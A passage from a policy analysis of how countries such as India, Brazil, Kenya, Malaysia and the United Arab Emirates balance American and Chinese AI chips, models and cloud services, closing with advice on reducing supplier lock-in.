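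India's conduct is closest to selective alignment. It sides with the United States on hardware but remains a member of BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization alongside China.

#### Brazil

Brazil is open to large foreign investment in data centres, although Lula's speeches about domination suggest a country seeking self-reliance. In December 2025, the Chinese-owned company TikTok announced a data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará worth more than 200 billion reais. That is almost nine times the size of Brazil's national AI plan, which is worth 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) from 2024 to 2028.

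Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Huawei run cloud regions in or near São Paulo. Brazilian developers have also adapted foreign models. Maritaca AI, for example, made an early version of its Portuguese model Sabiá by training Meta's Llama further on Portuguese text.

The TikTok project is a weak point in what otherwise looks like successful hedging. If the data centre uses Nvidia chips, it probably needs American permission twice under the November rule, because it is in Brazil and because it would serve a company headquartered in Beijing. Brazil may have attracted Chinese money for a data centre whose chips Washington can withhold, and signing the WAICO agreement doesn't change that.

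#### Kenya

Huawei built Kenya's national data centre at Konza with a Chinese loan, while American investors and companies support many Kenyan startups. In May 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion plan for a data centre in Kenya running on geothermal power. Kenya has also joined India and Italy in a partnership to spread AI services, but it has no formal AI agreement with the United States. In *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, Munga (2026) finds that the United States and African countries are building partnerships "around each other rather than with each other".

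Some reports list Kenya as a founder of WAICO. Official statements and news reports have named only about 27 of the 38 signatories. Kenya isn't among them, but it may still have signed.

Kenya has already had a warning about the risks of working with both sides. In 2025, after President William Ruto visited Beijing and spoke warmly of China's role in the world, the chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee proposed a review of Kenya's status as a major non-NATO ally.

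Kenya's strongest technological dependence is older than the AI boom. M-Pesa, the mobile-money service that most Kenyan adults use, has run on a Huawei platform since 2015. Replacing the system that moves people's wages would take years, far longer than switching chatbots. If Huawei added AI fraud detection to the platform, Safaricom, which runs M-Pesa in Kenya, would find it hard to choose another supplier's.

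#### Malaysia

In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI processors by 2026. David Sacks cited this as proof that the Chinese AI stack had arrived. Within a day, the minister's office withdrew the remarks, and the trade ministry said it was not a government project.

Two months later, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting or passing on American AI chips, which was more or less what Washington wanted. Despite this cooperation, the US Commerce Department put Malaysia on the list of countries that need a licence in November 2026, perhaps because smugglers had kept using the country.

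Malaysia has gained a great deal by not choosing a side. American and Chinese companies have invested heavily in data centres in Johor, across the water from Singapore. Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* quotes Shinan Hao, a scholar in Shanghai, who thinks South-East Asian countries can benefit from this competition but may come under pressure to pick one system. Hudson Institute (2026), in research funded by Google, finds Chinese offers hard for the region to resist because they bring immediate benefits. But the new rule restricts data centres that use American chips to serve Chinese customers, which is a problem for Malaysia.

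#### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates made the clearest trade of Chinese technology for American. The Emirati AI company G42 used to work closely with Huawei, but it agreed to remove Chinese equipment to win American trust, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes how later agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia put American chips, clouds and models, rather than Chinese ones, at the centre of both countries' plans. Shaping Tomorrow reports that advanced Nvidia chips arrived in May 2026, a year after Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. In November, the Emirates, Qatar and Israel signed another AI pact with Washington, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026).

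Chinese data centres and telecoms equipment are still running across the Gulf, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). In 2025, an Emirati university and G42 released a reasoning model called K2 Think, which was meant to show Emirati independence. It still relied on both powers, because they built it on one of Alibaba's open Qwen models and ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras.

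The Emirates probably could not bring Huawei back into G42's data centres without losing their supply of chips. Washington may also ask for more. The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* argues that the latest American rules leave significant loopholes in the Gulf.

#### The common weakness

Brazil and Malaysia signed the WAICO agreement, and India and the Emirates joined Pax Silica, but all four need American chips. Nvidia supplied the processors for 52% of the AI infrastructure projects that CNAS tracked worldwide, according to a count Joshi cites. Choosing Chinese models doesn't yet avoid this dependence. Chinese labs trained only two of 22 models from 2025 on Chinese chips, according to CSIS's *An Open Door*. Non-alignment in AI is therefore fairly real for models and agreements but mostly rhetorical for advanced hardware.

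### South Korea, Singapore and India as "swing states"

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, offers a more hopeful theory about countries between the two powers. Regulators rely on procedures such as tests, audits and certificates because nobody can fully explain why a large AI model gives a particular answer, and because companies and governments have reasons to keep their models' details secret. Since Washington and Beijing can't easily check each other's claims, a third country with auditors that both trust could gain influence over the rules. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and describes three ways they use their position.

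South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it relies on the United States for defence. When Washington restricted chipmaking equipment in 2022, Seoul negotiated waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their Chinese factories. This gave the companies time to adjust before investing billions of dollars. Washington signalled in 2025 that it might withdraw the waivers, then replaced them with annual approvals, so South Korea can delay only as long as Washington allows it.

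Singapore practises selective alignment. It works with the United States, China and the EU on separate subjects, and it publishes voluntary AI governance rules that companies elsewhere can copy. Tran argues that Singapore's certificates are influential across South-East Asia because much of the region's data passes through its cables and data centres. That may be true of AI products, but the November list of countries with a high risk of chip diversion still included Singapore, despite its reputation.

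India **mediates between rival norms**. Tran credits it with using the 2023 G20 summit to shift the discussion of AI from precaution and security towards development and inclusion. Once enough governments accept a slogan such as "AI for All" as the starting point, powerful countries have to explain their positions in those terms. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which fits this account. But the declaration was not binding, which suggests that India can change what governments say about AI more easily than what they do.

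The theory is hard to apply to most developing countries. South Korea and Singapore are rich, and South Korea makes most of the memory that AI chips need. India is poorer but has the world's largest population and a very large software industry. Togo has none of these advantages, and nobody is waiting for its decision, so delaying it would have no effect.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because Tran doesn't compare the three countries with one that tried the same tactics and failed. Their influence might come from the chips, ports and markets they already had, in which case the tactics added little. Tran acknowledges that the study doesn't offer a complete causal theory and that it leaves out Brazil, Indonesia and the Emirates.

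### Four types of Southern governance

Cai and Guan cover far more countries. They sort the Global South by what each country is able to do, judged on infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulators, and by what it wants from AI governance. This produces four types:

- **Development-first:** most African Union members, which want AI to serve development goals.
- **Rule-balancing:** the ASEAN countries, which adapt outside rules through non-binding regional guidelines.
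- **Sovereignty-shaping:** India, Brazil, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which want technology and rules of their own.
- **External-embedding:** Pacific island and Caribbean states, which rely on templates from bodies such as UNESCO.

Cai and Guan treat capability as the main explanation, because a government can choose only what it is able to do. This seems right, since a Pacific island with three civil servants working on technology will copy someone else's rules whatever its ideology.

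However, a country's category is a weak predictor of whom it buys from. Brazil and the Emirates share a category, but Brazil signed up to WAICO while the Emirates rebuilt its main technology company around American chips. Kenya also has much more to bargain with than most other African Union members.

The report's main political finding is that the Global South is unlikely to become an organised "third pole" soon, because its members differ too much in their capabilities, suppliers and preferences. Cai and Guan expect looser cooperation on affordable computing, open models, local-language data and AI for public services.

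Both authors work at Fudan, a Chinese state university, and they published the report for the same Shanghai conference at which Xi launched WAICO. They describe American influence in terms of export controls and corporate power, and Chinese influence as "an alternative cooperative narrative", which is rather generous to China. A divided South would also give China more room to bring countries together. But the finding that the South is divided doesn't depend on trusting them. India and Brazil, two of the largest democracies in the group, have joined rival organisations, and the countries that Washington now requires to apply for chip licences haven't formed a visible common front.

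### Which models people use

People who claim that Chinese AI is winning the developing world usually point to open-weight models. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) cites a summer 2026 count from Hugging Face, where developers share models. Developers had uploaded more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, while Google's models came second with 83,000.

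These figures are global, so they don't show which models Kenyans or Brazilians use. They also measure developers' activity rather than how many people use a model. One hobbyist can add a dozen to Qwen's count by uploading slightly different versions, even if nobody runs them. A model that answers questions for a million farmers adds only one, or none if its developer keeps it private. The comparison also leaves out closed models such as ChatGPT, which have no public derivatives.

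App downloads can overstate how many people use a model. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, in the weeks after its release, but many who downloaded it may have tried it once out of curiosity. Web traffic data leave out people who reach a model through WhatsApp, a bank's app or a government service, and count visits through a VPN under the wrong country.

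The best country estimates suggest more modest use of Chinese chatbots. In January 2026, Microsoft put DeepSeek's market share at between 11% and 14% in Ethiopia, Niger, Uganda and Zimbabwe, compared with 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. Most people who have a choice seem to use something other than DeepSeek. Microsoft sells a competing product and has to estimate use from incomplete data, but the pattern makes sense given where ChatGPT is available.

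Chinese models may well lead among developers who build their own services, while American chatbots lead among ordinary users. Nobody has published good 2026 figures for what governments, hospitals and banks in developing countries use, and these users would find it hardest to switch.

### India and the Gulf as suppliers

Countries also have more and more suppliers to choose from. Dhanani, writing for the American think tank CSIS in October 2026, treats India and the Gulf states as suppliers in their own right, and the growing range of suppliers as a challenge to American leadership.

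The Gulf mainly supplies money and computing power. ORF Middle East, a think tank, describes the region as a third pool of AI capital after the United States and China. Mubadala, an Emirati fund, manages $327 billion. The Emirates' $1 billion initiative for Africa is over a hundred times the total that donors have committed to the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund.

Gulf computing power isn't independent of Washington. The Middle East Institute's *Why the U.S. Should Build Data Centers in Dubai and Riyadh* recommends the Gulf as a base for serving Asia and Africa because it would be "U.S.-aligned". If a Ghanaian bank rented Nvidia chips from G42 to depend less on Microsoft, it would gain a second supplier, but American export rules would still apply to the chips.

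War also poses a physical risk to data centres in West Asia. Takshashila Institution's *Impact Of The West Asian War On AI Development and Diffusion* (2026) argues that the conflict could make India an alternative site for them if the country reforms its electricity sector.

India's most distinctive export is software for public services. Ethiopia and the Philippines, for example, run their national identity systems on MOSIP, an open-source platform from an institute in Bengaluru. A government can keep using open-source software even if it falls out with India. This gives some support to the claim in NDTV's *India's AI Impact Goes Beyond the US-China Binary* that India offers digital systems without lock-in. AI services from Indian companies may still create lock-in. If they run on an American model in an American cloud, the buyer depends on the Indian supplier as well as the American ones.

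### Does mixing suppliers double the dependence?

A country with both an American and a Chinese supplier may have given two governments the power to hurt it, unless each supplier can replace the other.

Suppose two suppliers each have an independent 5% chance of cutting a country off in a given year. A hospital system that can run on either one has a 0.25% chance of being stopped, because both would have to cut the country off. If the system needs both, because one provides the data centre and the other the model, either can stop it and the risk rises to 9.75%, which is higher than the 5% risk of relying on a single supplier for everything.

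Many countries that "mix and match" Chinese and American suppliers need both, which is riskier than being able to switch between them. TikTok's data centre in Brazil needs Chinese money and, most likely, American chips. A Kenyan farming app with American investors may reach its users over a Chinese-built network. These arrangements bring in more money and technology, but they don't provide a backup if one supplier withdraws. Even two cloud companies that look interchangeable may both depend on Nvidia.

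Suppliers can also exploit a customer without cutting it off. If switching to a competitor would cost a ministry $500,000, its supplier can overcharge it by nearly $100,000 a year on a five-year contract before switching becomes worthwhile. Lowering the switching cost to $100,000 would reduce the possible overcharge to $20,000 a year, even if the ministry never switched.

Governments have several ways to make leaving cheaper:

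- **Contracts** can require the supplier to help with a move, give long notice before ending a service and accept early cancellation at a fixed price.
- **Portable data** means that the ministry holds a full, current copy of its records in a format that other systems can read. It should also keep its own test questions, so that it can check a replacement quickly.
- **Open models** let the ministry change the hosting company without changing the model.
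- **Practice** matters too. A ministry could run its service on the backup for one day a year, because a backup that nobody has tried may not work.

In Uganda, the developer of Sunflower, a model for Ugandan languages, easily switched from a Chinese base model to an American one, which required no change in foreign policy. The developer built Sunflower on Alibaba's Qwen 3 but chose Google's open Gemma for newer work. Munga explains that small Gemma models cost about as much to train, need less computing power to run, fit on phones and can handle speech, which helps people who can't read well.

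None of these measures substitutes for having chips. A contract can't oblige an American company to break American export law, and a portable copy of the data is of little use without computers to run the service. Governments that own their hardware at least have a few years to react if exports are cut off.

For India, Brazil, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, the sceptic is mostly right about advanced chips but mostly wrong about models and cloud services, where these countries have the engineers and buying power to insist on good terms. Kenya is in between, because its developers can switch models as easily as Uganda's, but switching platforms would be very expensive for M-Pesa.

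The case against running a second AI system as a backup is strongest in countries such as Togo and Malawi. A second system needs a second set of skills, and a ministry with four engineers can't spare two of them to maintain it. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* warns that high public debt leaves many governments little room for expensive AI policies, and recommends that they improve the conditions for using AI instead. A small country would probably do better with one main supplier, a short contract and its own copy of its data. For its most important services, it could keep a small open model on a local machine and share the engineers who maintain it with neighbouring countries.
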